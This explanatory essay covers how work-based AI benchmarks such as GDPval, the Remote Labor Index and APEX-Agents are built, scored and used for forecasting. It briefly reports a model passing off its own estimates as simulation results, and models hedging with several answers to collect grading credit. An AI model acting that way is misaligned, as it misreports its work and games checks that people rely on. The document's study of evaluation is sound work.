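# Benchmarks of economically valuable work: how to build them, keep them informative, and forecast AI progress from them

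## What a benchmark of real work is, and why exam-style tests became less informative

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them, which researchers use to compare AI systems. For most of the history of language models (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT), the tasks were exam questions, puzzles or short exercises. Since 2025, several companies and research groups have instead built benchmarks from economically valuable work, meaning work that someone pays for, measured by wages, prices or hours. They want to know how much of that work AI systems can already do and, by tracking scores from one model to the next, how soon the systems will do more.

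One such task comes from GDPval, a benchmark that OpenAI published in September 2025; the conference poster for *GDPval* includes the full task. The model acts as a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii, where incoming members can live on the property while they buy or build a house there. The concierge team handles the reservations. The model receives two Word files, one with the steps for entering a reservation and one with screenshots, and must turn them into a PDF manual for the whole team. The manual has to be illustrated, professionally branded and suitable for both print and screen. To grade it, someone from the same occupation compares it with a manual made by an experienced professional, without knowing which is which, and picks the better one.

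MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), by contrast, is a multiple-choice exam from 2020 that covers history, genetics, international law and many other subjects. A question of this type might ask which of four treaties governs mining on the seabed. The model answers with a letter, a program checks it against an answer key, and random guessing earns about 25%. Marking is cheap and objective, but people don't answer such questions for a living. The concierge task has no answer key, and much of its difficulty lies in work the exam leaves out, such as opening files, matching pictures to steps and producing something a colleague could use.

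The PDF is the task's deliverable, the finished product the task asks for. Other tasks may ask for a spreadsheet, a video, a design or a program. Making a deliverable usually takes more than one reply, so most systems tested are agents. An agent is a language model that works in steps, using tools such as a browser, files and a command line, and reading the result of each action before taking the next. The software that provides the tools and memory and runs this loop is called the scaffold, or "harness" in many papers. Claude Code and Codex are well-known scaffolds. A score on a work benchmark therefore measures the model and scaffold together.

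### How the exams ran out

When MMLU appeared, the best model, GPT-3, got 43.9% of the questions right. GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025 (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Around 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot score much above 93% by answering correctly. Leading models since 2024 have all scored between 88% and 93%, and a gap of a point or two between them may be noise. AI companies have stopped reporting MMLU scores.

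A test is saturated when the best systems score so near the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. Its headroom is the distance between the best current score and the highest score the test can meaningfully give. A model that scores 90% on MMLU is ten points below a perfect score but can meaningfully gain only about three.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 text-based benchmarks and rated 29 as highly or very highly saturated. The paper distinguishes saturation from stagnation, in which the top models score close together but well below the ceiling, perhaps because they all lack the same ability or because the test is too noisy to separate them. A stagnated test can become useful again when a new kind of model arrives. The paper's index measures only how closely the top five models score and uses the best observed score as the ceiling,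 so some of the 29 may be stagnated rather than saturated. Even among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated. Keeping the test questions private made no visible difference, but this finding is weak because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private.

When models saturate an exam, researchers have usually responded with a harder one. The top score on Humanity's Last Exam, which MMLU's lead author helped create in early 2025, was initially 13.4% and had reached 44.7% by April 2026. Models have nearly reached the maximum score on other hard tests. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3.

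As Akhtar and colleagues point out, if a test is valid and the top models cluster near its ceiling, the models have probably mastered the task. A model that scores 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 can do very hard mathematics. But the test can no longer measure further improvement, and it could never show whether the same model would produce a usable manual for a golf club.

### Software, where a program could still do the marking

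Programming gave researchers a way to test something close to real work without human graders. SWE-bench, published in 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts from an issue, such as a bug report, that the project's developers resolved. The model receives the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes its own change. The change must then pass a set of automated tests hidden from the model. Some of these tests fail on the old code and check that the change fixes the problem, while the others already pass and check that it doesn't break anything else. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, whose scores became standard in announcements of new models.

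Then progress slowed, with the top score moving from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. Engineers judged 59.4% of them materially flawed. The most common flaw was a test that required some detail the issue never mentioned. In one case the tests imported a function by the name `get_annotation`, so a correct repair that used any other name failed. The flawed tasks number 82, about 16% of the whole set, so a model that solved every other task and none of these would score around 84%. That is about three points above the top score, which had appeared to leave 19 points of room for improvement.

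Some models were nonetheless passing tasks that should have been close to impossible. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them. In one, its written reasoning recalled a parameter from the software's release notes. The hidden tests required that parameter, but the task description did not specify it. This is contamination, which means that test tasks or answers are in a model's training data. OpenAI probed three models, one of its own and one each from Anthropic and Google. For at least some tasks, each could reproduce the original human repair or exact wording from the task description.

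In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended a successor with longer tasks, SWE-bench Pro. The best pass rate on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. If 30% are broken, at least ten points of that 80.3% came from broken tasks. Some of those passes could be due to contamination, or to tests that check too little and accept an incomplete repair, a fault the auditors also found.

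By then a high score on SWE-bench Verified partly reflected memory, and the benchmark had lost construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. The idea comes from psychology, and *Measuring what Matters* (2025) traces it to tests for things that nobody can verify directly, such as personality. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) likewise treats an AI capability as a theoretical quantity that can't be measured directly the way height can. Even an uncontaminated test can lack validity if it covers too little of its subject. MMLU includes law questions, but even with a perfect answer key and no contamination, such questions would be a poor measure of legal work, because lawyers spend their days drafting, negotiating and finding out what the client wants.

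### Tests built from paid jobs

Newer benchmarks are meant to close that gap by taking their tasks from real jobs. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer used freelance software projects with their real payouts. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) presents GDPval as the next step, expanding from software to 44 occupations that include nurses, lawyers and film editors. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) assembled 240 finished projects, most of them from freelancers, each with the brief, the input files and the professional's own deliverable. In one project, shown in Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the client wants a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different centre stone.

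More benchmarks of real work followed in 2026. APEX-Agents, tracked in Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, sets multi-hour assignments from investment banking, corporate law and management consulting. For Agents' Last Exam, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) collected workflows from more than 250 experts in 55 fields. The research group Epoch AI tested the leading models on its own staff's tasks for the Epoch Automation Reports, and *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) summarises those reports. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) left most of the economy out of *GDPx* to concentrate on fields such as chip design and quantitative trading, where they expect the first large AI revenues.

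| Benchmark | Unit of work | Top score |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | One request, usually with reference files | 47.6% wins or ties against professionals (September 2025); about 74% (spring 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | A whole freelance project | 2.5% of projects (2025); 16.1% (July 2026, Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*) |
| APEX-Agents | A multi-hour professional assignment | 75.5% (September 2026) |
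| Agents' Last Exam | An expert's past project | Under 10% on the hardest tier (2026) |
| Epoch Automation Reports | A regular task of Epoch's staff | 65% of rubric items (October 2026) |
| GDPx | A task from one of eleven high-value fields | 12% (November 2026) |

The figures in the last column measure different things, so they can't be read as a ranking. The Remote Labor Index's 16.1% is an automation rate, the share of projects on which evaluators judge the AI's deliverable at least as good as the paid professional's, and it amounts to dozens of acceptable projects. Epoch's 65% is the average share of criteria in a marking rubric that the AI's output met. A score that high can occur without any acceptable work, since Hong and colleagues say that every one of those tasks would have been sent back for revision or rejected if a human had submitted it.

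### Three aims that pull against one another

A good work benchmark needs realistic tasks and acceptance standards, which should resemble what a client or employer asks for and accepts. It needs reliable scoring, so that competent graders reach the same verdict and the verdict is right. It also needs lasting headroom, or the effort of building it will yield only a few months of information. Sun and colleagues use a slightly different list (realism, breadth and verifiability) and argue that existing benchmarks often give up one of the three. Benchmarks also often give up one of the three aims described here, and money alone doesn't remove the conflict between them.

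The rules for admitting tasks to Agents' Last Exam show how realism can conflict with reliable scoring. Its organisers reject "Design an RPG game with monsters" because it offers nothing a grader could check objectively. They accept the task of reproducing a particular existing game, because a program can play the same moves in both versions and compare the maps, characters and events. This makes the scoring far more reliable. But people who commission a game mostly want a new one, and the task no longer includes deciding what would make it good.

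Leaving out work that AI can already do gives a benchmark more headroom but makes it less realistic. Mazeika and colleagues excluded content writing from the Remote Labor Index because models could complete many such projects and including them would have taught little. That was sensible test design, but it means the 2.5% result from 2025 describes remote freelance work without one of the parts AI handled best. Epoch later removed a basic chart-making task once Anthropic's Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and it now partly automates that step in its daily work. Such benchmarks are meant to detect tasks passing from people to AI, but in this case the task was dropped from the score when that happened.

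The conflict between headroom and reliable scoring is less obvious. The easiest way to get headroom is to keep the tasks that models fail, but those include every task with faulty grading, and the faulty tasks make up a growing share of the remainder as models improve. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified shows how severe this problem can become. Human graders avoid hidden tests with arbitrary requirements, but they take time and can disagree. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), each comparison took over an hour on average, and experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. Agreement on the Remote Labor Index was 94.4%, but many of the failures there were glaring, and Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the AI's work gets more complex.

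Patwardhan and colleagues suggest keeping headroom indefinitely by replacing the human professional in the comparison with ever stronger models. There would always be something left to beat, but a win rate against the previous best model would no longer compare AI with the people who do the job.

### What this means for a forecaster

Forecasters who extrapolate benchmark scores need those scores to keep changing as models improve. MMLU has been almost uninformative since 2024, and a forecaster who relied on it would have seen progress stop while the top score on Humanity's Last Exam more than tripled. Saturation can also make estimates less certain. METR, a research group, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. In early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest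 tasks, and its time horizon was estimated at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Lee explains that nobody could tell whether the apparent sudden acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. METR has since moved to harder tasks. Scores near the bottom of a scale are uninformative too. In the original Remote Labor Index results, first and second place scored 2.5% and 2.1%, a difference of one project.

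Scores also have to rise because models are getting better at the work being tested. OpenAI concluded that gains on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had met in training, so extrapolating from the later scores would have forecast memorisation. GDPval has a milder version of the problem, because its prompts spell out the whole assignment. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the context. GDPval scores therefore track how well models carry out well-specified assignments. Models' ability to find out what needs doing might improve faster or more slowly, and the standard scores don't measure it.

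Lee expects the gap between what researchers can measure and what people care about to grow as tasks lengthen from hours to weeks. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, are more hopeful about the Remote Labor Index, GDPval and APEX-Agents. They expect progress on all three to correlate with real usefulness, but they think the tasks are so self-contained that even a high score would not mean AI could automate an entire profession.

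## Deciding which work to test

A benchmark score is an average over tasks, so the choice of tasks largely determines what the score can measure. A sampling frame is the list from which a sample is drawn. Nobody keeps a complete list of paid work with the files for each task, so benchmark builders have drawn instead on wage statistics, freelance marketplaces, chatbot logs and surveys of workers, and ended up with quite different sets of tasks.

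### From wage statistics down to tasks

OpenAI's GDPval started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, including manufacturing, health care and government. It assigned each occupation to the sector that employs the most workers in that occupation. Within each sector, it ranked occupations by total wages, roughly the number of people employed times their average pay, and selected the top five that were mainly digital. One sector supplied only four. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year. Ranking by total wages favours occupations that are large as well as those that pay well. Because each sector is ranked separately, an occupation can be included with lower total wages than one that came sixth in another sector.

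*GDPval* used O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what people do in each occupation, to decide which occupations were digital. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, labelled each listed task as digital or not. The researchers then weighted the tasks by relevance, importance and frequency in O\*NET's surveys, and counted an occupation as digital if its digital tasks carried at least 60% of the weight. An occupation at 65% therefore qualifies, although about a third of its work is not digital and cannot appear in the test.

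Wage statistics don't show which duties the wages pay for, so OpenAI then relied on people who do the jobs. It hired professionals with at least four years' experience (14 on average) and turned away about nine in ten applicants. They wrote tasks from their own work and matched each one to O\*NET's task list, and at least three reviewers checked each task. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. OpenAI published 220 of them, five for each occupation, and its headline results come from that subset.

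The five public tasks per occupation are very few to represent a whole job, and even the full set's 30 are not many. The public tasks involve 26 of O\*NET's 41 broad work activities but only 208 of its 1,470 specific tasks. Experts gave the full set an average of 4.43 out of 5 for how well each task represented their occupation. This suggests that the individual tasks are representative, but it doesn't show that together they cover the job, because 30 versions of the same typical report could earn the same rating. *GDPval* describes the set as a limited first version and attributes the restricted choice of sectors and occupations to budget.

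### From freelance projects up

Mazeika and colleagues considered O\*NET for the Remote Labor Index but instead used the categories of Upwork, a freelance marketplace. O\*NET lists activities such as "Read materials to determine needed actions", which apply to almost any job, so a benchmark can cover many of them without covering much work. It also describes the continuing responsibilities of long-term employees, while freelancers deliver finished projects.

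The Remote Labor Index kept 43 of Upwork's 64 categories, mostly ones where a single person could finish the work remotely and an evaluator could judge it immediately. Its team advertised in each category for freelancers willing to sell samples of past work. They recruited 358, who had verified accounts and an average of 89 previous jobs, and bought 550 projects from them for about $41 each. After review and cleaning, 207 projects from freelance platforms remained. The team added 33 more by searching for rarer kinds of work, which included approaching people who had posted digital work online. The final 240 projects cover 23 of Upwork's categories, and video, 3D modelling, graphic design, games, audio and architecture are among the largest.

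Most of these projects have a price that a client paid, whereas OpenAI estimated the value of GDPval's tasks by multiplying the expert's hours by the median hourly wage for the occupation. The median GDPval task takes four hours and is valued at $147, while the median Remote Labor Index project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few very large projects raise the Remote Labor Index averages to 28.9 hours and $633. Freelancers reported these figures themselves, and some gave what they considered a fair price for redoing the work rather than the amount a client had paid. About one project in six has no recorded hours.

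The projects resemble the freelance market well in length, since their average completion time matches that of 275 completed jobs from a random sample of Upwork freelancers. The evidence on the mix of work is weaker, because Mazeika and colleagues had a language model sort the names of Upwork's categories, not individual jobs. They note that the jobs themselves lean more towards software. Their recruiting probably added to the difference, because they posted one advertisement per category, however busy the category was. The index therefore reflects the kinds of project on the market better than how often clients order each kind. Freelancers also had to own the rights to whatever they sold, which probably excluded much confidential work.

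*UpBench* (2025), a benchmark of freelance jobs, reports that SWE-Lancer's payouts for software work are sums that clients actually paid. A model's score can therefore be given as earnings, hence the question in SWE-Lancer's title of whether models can "earn $1 million" from such work. The client and the freelancer agreed on each payout before anyone used the job to test AI, so benchmark builders had no influence on it. But each payout is still one client's price, and the same repair might cost more if the client is in a hurry or the freelancer lives somewhere expensive.

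### Work people already give to AI, and work they would like to give it

A benchmark can also start from what people ask AI to do. Somerstep, Guha and colleagues (2026), in *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability*, used WildChat, a public collection of about 3.2 million exchanges with ChatGPT. They kept the unique English conversations and used a language model to pick out the 789,768 (47%) that were related to work. A model summarised each request, a search found the three closest O\*NET tasks, and another model discarded the poor matches. The arts, business, finance, programming, mathematics and some sciences were heavily represented relative to their share of US employment. Legal services had the lowest use of any white-collar field.

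The team then picked nine occupations that appeared often in the logs and for which it could find enough software tools. The model Kimi-k2.5 wrote nearly 5,000 test scenarios covering 130 O\*NET tasks, or several hundred scenarios per occupation, compared with 30 tasks per occupation in GDPval.

Chat logs show real demand, but they are a risky source of tasks for a benchmark meant to forecast AI progress. People mostly bring a chatbot the work they expect it to do well, so their requests lean towards tasks AI already handles. If models suddenly became good at legal work, a benchmark built from chat logs would contain little of it until lawyers changed their habits. The WildChat logs also go back to GPT-3.5. Matching chats to O\*NET tasks can mislead too. Protective services, a group that includes the police, ranked surprisingly high because O\*NET lists translation among its tasks and many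 users had asked for translations.

*JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests AI on work that workers would like to hand over to it. The benchmark draws on WorkBank, a survey in which more than 1,500 workers rated the duties of their own occupation by how much they wanted AI to take them on. Li and colleagues kept occupations with an average rating above 3 on the five-point scale, ranked them by total wages and arrived at 35. Each of the 130 tasks is based on a duty that also scored above 3.

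JobBench objects that benchmarks which select work by economic value tell "a replacement story", because they test which deliverables an agent can produce in place of a professional and ignore what the professional wants help with. In one GDPval task about journalism, for example, the model edits a story from a packet of sources that somebody has already assembled, but the reporters in JobBench's survey most wanted to delegate checking reference material. In the JobBench version, the agent has to compare several years of water-quality data with federal guidance, verify where the readings exceed the limits and identify the communities at high risk.

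A GDPval designer could answer that workers' wishes don't matter if the question is how much paid work AI can do. Employers and clients usually decide what to automate, and they will want to automate expensive work whether or not workers enjoy it. A forecaster who tested only the tasks workers want automated would miss the changes they most fear. The designer could add that Li and colleagues also rank occupations by total wages, so they still select by economic value and only add a filter. And one pair of journalism tasks is weak evidence against a benchmark with 30 tasks per occupation.

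This answer seems right for forecasting, but the objection exposes a gap in GDPval's method. GDPval uses wages to choose occupations but has no comparable rule for choosing duties within them. Experts who must write a self-contained task will be tempted to start with sources already gathered, because the search for them is harder to write down. JobBench has an explicit rule, which is to choose duties that people want to be rid of, but those duties may take up little of their week.

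Li and colleagues also filtered JobBench's tasks by running several agents on each one repeatedly. They kept a task only if the runs together met more than 90% of the marking criteria. This removes many faulty tasks, but it also removes work that none of those agents can do yet. Mazeika and colleagues did roughly the reverse when they left out writing because AI could already do much of it.

### How far benchmarks lean towards programming

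*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compares 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with employment and pay across 1,016 US occupations. Three large benchmarks hold about two-thirds of those tasks. Many tasks within the large benchmarks are similar, so the researchers sampled each one in small batches until new tasks stopped adding new kinds of work, which left 10,288 tasks overall. GPT-5 matched each task to O\*NET's job families and work activities, and human annotators agreed with its matches about 90% of the time.

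Computing and mathematical occupations employ 7.6% of US workers, but Wang and colleagues found benchmark tasks "overwhelmingly concentrated" in them. The eight benchmarks they class as software engineering supplied 2,572 of the sampled tasks, a quarter of the total, and some tasks in the other 35 benchmarks also involve computing. Management accounted for 1.4% of the sampled tasks, architecture and engineering for 0.7%, and law for 0.3%. Yet they estimate that 88% of management work is digital, as is about 70% of the work in law and in architecture and engineering.

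Within jobs, benchmarks similarly concentrate on a few activities, mainly getting information and working with computers. These account for 3.1% and 2.4% of employment after weighting for how much each activity matters in each occupation. Benchmarks rarely test interaction with other people, which is part of most jobs. Wang and colleagues attribute this pattern to builders favouring work whose instructions are easy to write and whose results are easy to check.

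The exact shares depend on how many tasks the researchers drew from each benchmark. ColBench, a set of automatically generated tasks that they class as software engineering, supplied 860, while nearly all the others supplied 300 or fewer. A different sampling rule would change the shares, though probably not enough to make 0.3% a fair share for law. Wang and colleagues also point out that software is useful in many fields. A model that programs better may therefore get better at other work too, but a coding benchmark can't show whether it does.

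A benchmark covers a category if at least one of its tasks falls in it, so it can cover a field without testing it in depth. GDPval has the broadest coverage of the 43 benchmarks. Its 220 public tasks cover 47.8% of the job families and 58.5% of the activities, while SWE-Lancer covers 8.7% and 12.2%. All 43 benchmarks together cover only 56.5% of the job families. The Remote Labor Index covers 21.7%, but that figure is based on only nine of its projects because nearly all the others are private.

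### How the weights change the score

Even after builders have chosen the tasks, they have to decide how much each one counts. If s is the model's result on a task and w is the weight of that task, then

overall score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

Suppose a benchmark has ten tasks from each of three occupations. The figures here are invented.

| Occupation | Model's success rate | Hours per task | Total wages of the occupation |
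|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers | 80% | 1 | $60 billion |
| Software developers | 60% | 5 | $240 billion |
| Operations managers | 20% | 14 | $300 billion |

- **Equal weights:** (80 + 60 + 20) / 3 = 53%
- **Weights by total wages:** (60 × 80 + 240 × 60 + 300 × 20) / 600 = 42%
- **Weights by hours:** (1 × 80 + 5 × 60 + 14 × 20) / 20 = 33%

All three figures come from the same model doing the same work. The 53% is the share of tasks it completes, and the 33% is the share of human working time those tasks represent. The 42% estimates the share of these occupations' work it would complete, weighted by wages, if the ten tasks are typical of each job.

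The weights also change the trend a forecaster sees. If the next model gains 20 points on the bookkeeping tasks and nothing elsewhere, the equally weighted score rises by 6.7 points, the wage-weighted score by 2 and the hour-weighted score by 1. If it gains the same 20 points on the management tasks instead, the equally weighted score still rises by 6.7, but the wage-weighted score rises by 10 and the hour-weighted score by 14. Someone who follows only the equally weighted score can't tell these two models apart.

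GDPval's headline score weights every occupation equally because each has the same number of tasks. Wages determine which occupations are included but don't affect their weight, so concierges count as much as lawyers. *GDPval* also reports that 2025 models did best on tasks that take under two hours and steadily worse on longer ones. Weighting tasks by hours would therefore have lowered the models' scores.

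Weighting projects by price changes the ranking of systems in the Remote Labor Index. Alongside the automation rate, Mazeika and colleagues report dollars earned, the total price of the projects a system completed acceptably. In the original 2025 results, the leading agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects but earned $1,720 of $143,991, or 1.2%, because its successes were mostly cheap projects. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each completed 2.1% of projects, but Grok 4 earned $858 and Sonnet 4.5 earned $1,280. GPT-5 completed 1.7% and earned $1,180, more than Grok 4.

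Weighting tasks by dollar value makes a benchmark's score depend heavily on a few big jobs, even though it seems the natural choice for measuring economic value. The most expensive project in the Remote Labor Index cost $22,500, about 16% of the total. A system that completed only that project would have earned thirteen times as much as Manus, but its automation rate, the share of projects completed, would have been 0.4%. Weighting by hours has the same weakness, since GDPval's longest task takes 605 hours, about 5% of the total for its 1,320 tasks. Reporting both dollars earned and the automation rate, as the Remote Labor Index does, at least lets readers see when a jump comes from one large project.

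### Work that none of these frames reaches

All four benchmarks leave out physical work, even in occupations they count as covered. GDPval includes nurses among its 44 occupations, for example, but tests models only on nurses' paperwork and analysis. A high score on those tasks is little evidence that a model could help with bedside care.

Work with other people is nearly as scarce. GDPval leaves out tasks that depend on communication between people, personal data, proprietary software or a lot of tacit knowledge (know-how that is hard to write down). The Remote Labor Index excludes tutoring, customer service, project management and anything else that requires a team or contact with the client. In some of Somerstep and colleagues' scenarios, a simulated user answers the agent's questions, but this is very different from working with a group of colleagues who disagree.

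These benchmarks also don't test agents on continuing responsibility. A manager who hires someone or approves a budget, for example, has to live with the result and fix it if it goes wrong. Mazeika and colleagues excluded open-ended contracts and work that takes time to judge, such as search engine optimisation, where the client may wait months to see whether a website rises in the rankings. Even the 605-hour task in GDPval ends when the professional hands over the files.

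Builders leave this work out because it is hard to put into files or hard to judge quickly, and AI may well be weaker at it. Mazeika and colleagues accept that a system with a perfect score on their index could still do worse than people on the work they excluded. A forecaster who treats a benchmark score as the share of a whole job that AI can do will therefore probably overestimate that share.

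The frames also cover past work, mostly from one country. O\*NET describes American occupations, GDPval's experts came mainly from the United States, Britain and Canada, and most of the Remote Labor Index projects with known dates are from the five years before its release. If cheap AI leads people to order work that nobody used to pay for, that work won't be in any of these samples.

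## Turning a real assignment into a repeatable test

The person who did a past assignment had the right software, knew what the client wanted and could phone someone if a file made no sense. To turn the assignment into a test, a benchmark builder has to replace all of that with instructions and files that a stranger could work from, so that every agent starts from the same point and is marked the same way.

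### From a finished project to a runnable task

Agents' Last Exam turns projects that experts have already completed into tasks. One task covers only one step in making a plastic part, simulating how molten plastic will fill a mould. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), the transcript of a talk by two of the benchmark's creators, describes the wider job using a plastic iPhone shell. An engineer turns a 2D blueprint into a 3D model, simulates the moulding to predict where the shell might fail under heat, and generates the paths that a cutting machine will follow.

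Sun and colleagues put each task through five stages. An advisory committee of practitioners first recruits specialists from across the benchmark's 55 subfields. A specialist then uploads a past project that took days or weeks, and AI tools on the submission website help to refine the proposal until it has five components:

| Component | In the mould-flow task |
|---|---|
| Description | Open the project, apply the given settings, simulate filling, packing, cooling and warping, and report the results |
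| Input files | A project file with the material and the shape of a mould that forms four pieces at once, a file of process settings, and a results template |
| Software | Moldex3D, a simulation program for injection moulding |
| Deliverable | The saved project and a results file with pressures, clamping force, times, volume and weight |
| Scoring | Reject a missing, malformed or empty results file, then compare each number with a hidden reference, allowing a 1% difference |

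In the third stage, reviewers give verdicts like those of an academic conference, from "major revision" to "strong accept". The organisers renamed "reject" to avoid discouraging contributors. Engineers then build the task. They set up a virtual machine (a simulated computer) with the software and files in place, write the scoring program and do a trial run. If they find a missing file or a gap in the logic, the system emails the specialist, who has to fix it. Finally, a committee of experts checks that the reference answer is right, that the agent has enough information to reach it, and that the scoring is neither impossibly strict nor too lenient. When the paper appeared, 323 of the 1,490 task instances were still waiting for this check.

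An instance is a single runnable case, and one workflow can supply several. In a metal-cutting task, for example, 18 workpieces share the same scoring program. The 1,490 instances come from 960 workflows, so the instance count overstates how many kinds of work they represent.

Claude Opus 4.7 set up the simulation for the mould-flow task correctly but scored only 0.476 out of 1. Some of the numbers it submitted were its own estimates rather than results from a finished simulation. A reader skimming the results file might have missed this, but an estimate rarely lands within 1% of the right answer.

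The trial run and the final review are needed because experts who write tasks often leave out things they take for granted. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026), which used an AI agent to examine tasks from 168 benchmarks, reports critical problems in more than a quarter of them, including ambiguous instructions, software conflicts and wrong reference answers. Removing the flawed tasks raised average performance by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and by 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks. Some of the agent's findings may be false alarms, but OpenAI's engineers also found many faults in SWE-bench Verified when they checked it by hand.

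### What the reviewers turn away

Two of the three admission rules in Agents' Last Exam are that a task must be representative and complex. A representative task matches current practice and uses the software experts would choose. For example, an architect turning a blueprint into a 3D model would typically use SolidWorks or Rhino rather than AutoCAD. Sun and colleagues reject "Apply a color filter in DaVinci" as too simple, because it is a single edit in a video-editing program. They accept moving a running cheetah into a video of another race, because the editor has to track the animal, cut it out of its background, place it in the new scene and match the colours.

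The third rule is that the result must be verifiable, so the organisers reject an original role-playing game but accept a copy of an existing one. If the only way to score a task is to ask an AI model whether the result looks right, they send it back for redesign or drop it.

The rules allow more than one correct answer. When a numerical answer can vary, experts set a range of answers that earn full credit. There are many valid ways to cut a piece of metal, so the scoring program checks that the tool never collides with anything and that the finished shape matches the reference. This follows a principle in *Good Benchmarks* (Bercovich, 2026), drawn from work on Terminal-Bench, that tests should check the outcome and leave the approach to the agent.

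However, checking only outcomes weakens the first rule. In some biology tasks, agents skip the 3D brain viewer that a scientist would use, read the underlying files from the command line, and still pass. Graphical software is the main tool in 34% of the public tasks, but agents do much of this work with scripts. An employer who only wants the result won't mind, but a pass on such a task is weak evidence that the agent could take over a half-finished project in the software its colleagues use.

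### Building the workplace first

A specialist who uploads a past project usually picks out the files that matter, but someone doing the work for the first time has to find them. Foody, Vidgen and Nitski (2026) describe workplace context in *Introducing APEX-Agents* as "messy, incomplete, and spread across documents and chat threads". Their company, Mercor, therefore built whole simulated workplaces, which it calls worlds, before writing the tasks.

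*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes 33 worlds that professionals created by acting out projects: 10 in investment banking, 11 in management consulting and 12 in corporate law. In one, consultants at a fictional firm help a wellness company plan five years of international expansion. For each project, one expert played the customer, and the others took roles such as partner, associate or analyst. Over five to ten days they sent emails, did research, and produced and revised spreadsheets, reports and slides. Each world contains the resulting files, 166 on average, and applications such as mail, chat and a calendar.

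Experts then wrote between eight and 20 tasks for each world, 480 in all. Each task is a single message. One asks for a company's price-earnings ratio to two decimal places, using the share price implied by a valuation model and the earnings per share from a particular set of accounts. The message is short because the remaining information is in the world's files, and the agent has to find the right ones.

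Role-play has practical advantages. Real client files are usually confidential, while a made-up project can be published in full, and the cost of creating each world is spread over about 15 tasks. But these worlds are simpler than a real office. Vidgen and colleagues made sure each one contains every file its tasks require, and they turned off web search to make results repeatable.

Experts tried draft tasks on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, then revised the tasks to make them harder. This gives the benchmark more headroom, but it may have put those three models at a disadvantage in the first results.

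Experts who had not worked on the finished tasks checked 96 of them by doing them from scratch. They found minor problems in the prompt, rubric or other details of 10%, and the team applied the fixes to the rest of the set. This check missed a larger problem that became obvious once models improved. *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) reports that models had begun to give several answers to the same question. For instance, if a task didn't specify whether to use the mean or the median, a model could supply both and get credit for the right one. This hedging is arguably correct when the information is missing, but a banker would normally choose one figure and build the valuation on it.

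Mercor then audited the tasks three times, cut the set to 240 and made sure that each had one correct answer. It put the missing details in emails, spreadsheets and other documents rather than in the prompt, because managers rarely write such complete instructions, and told the models that they might find useful context there. The grader now gives no credit for a hedged answer. Mercor reports that the top score has since reached 82.4%. The best agent on the original version scored 24.0%, but the tasks and grading rules were different.

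### Tasks that carry their own price

*OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the Chinese technology company Baidu, gives each task its own working time and price. The team began with 1,715 requests for office work that practitioners had proposed. Experts kept the 595 that met a real need and had a clear description and a clear deliverable. The team then kept the 282 that at least two of three senior experts considered long and difficult enough but still feasible for people, and chose 100 of them.

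The team rewrote the instructions to remove private information, ambiguities and subjective requirements, but kept the original casual wording where it could. It also rebuilt the input files with the help of a language model, and annotators corrected them by hand. All three senior experts had to approve the final version.

The team measured working time by having at least two junior office workers do each task without AI help, then averaging the two shortest valid times. The mean across the benchmark is 2.32 hours. For about a fifth of the tasks, practitioners supplied prices from similar work they had outsourced online. Three experts estimated prices for the rest. If one estimate was far from the other two, the team discarded it, so estimates of $4, $5 and $9 would give a price of $4.50.

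The average price is $6.86, or about $3 per hour of work, far less than in GDPval. Baidu's prices are in Chinese yuan and are for a junior assistant's work, whereas GDPval values professionals' time at American wages. Because an hour of work can be valued very differently from one benchmark to another, adding up dollars across them would make little sense.

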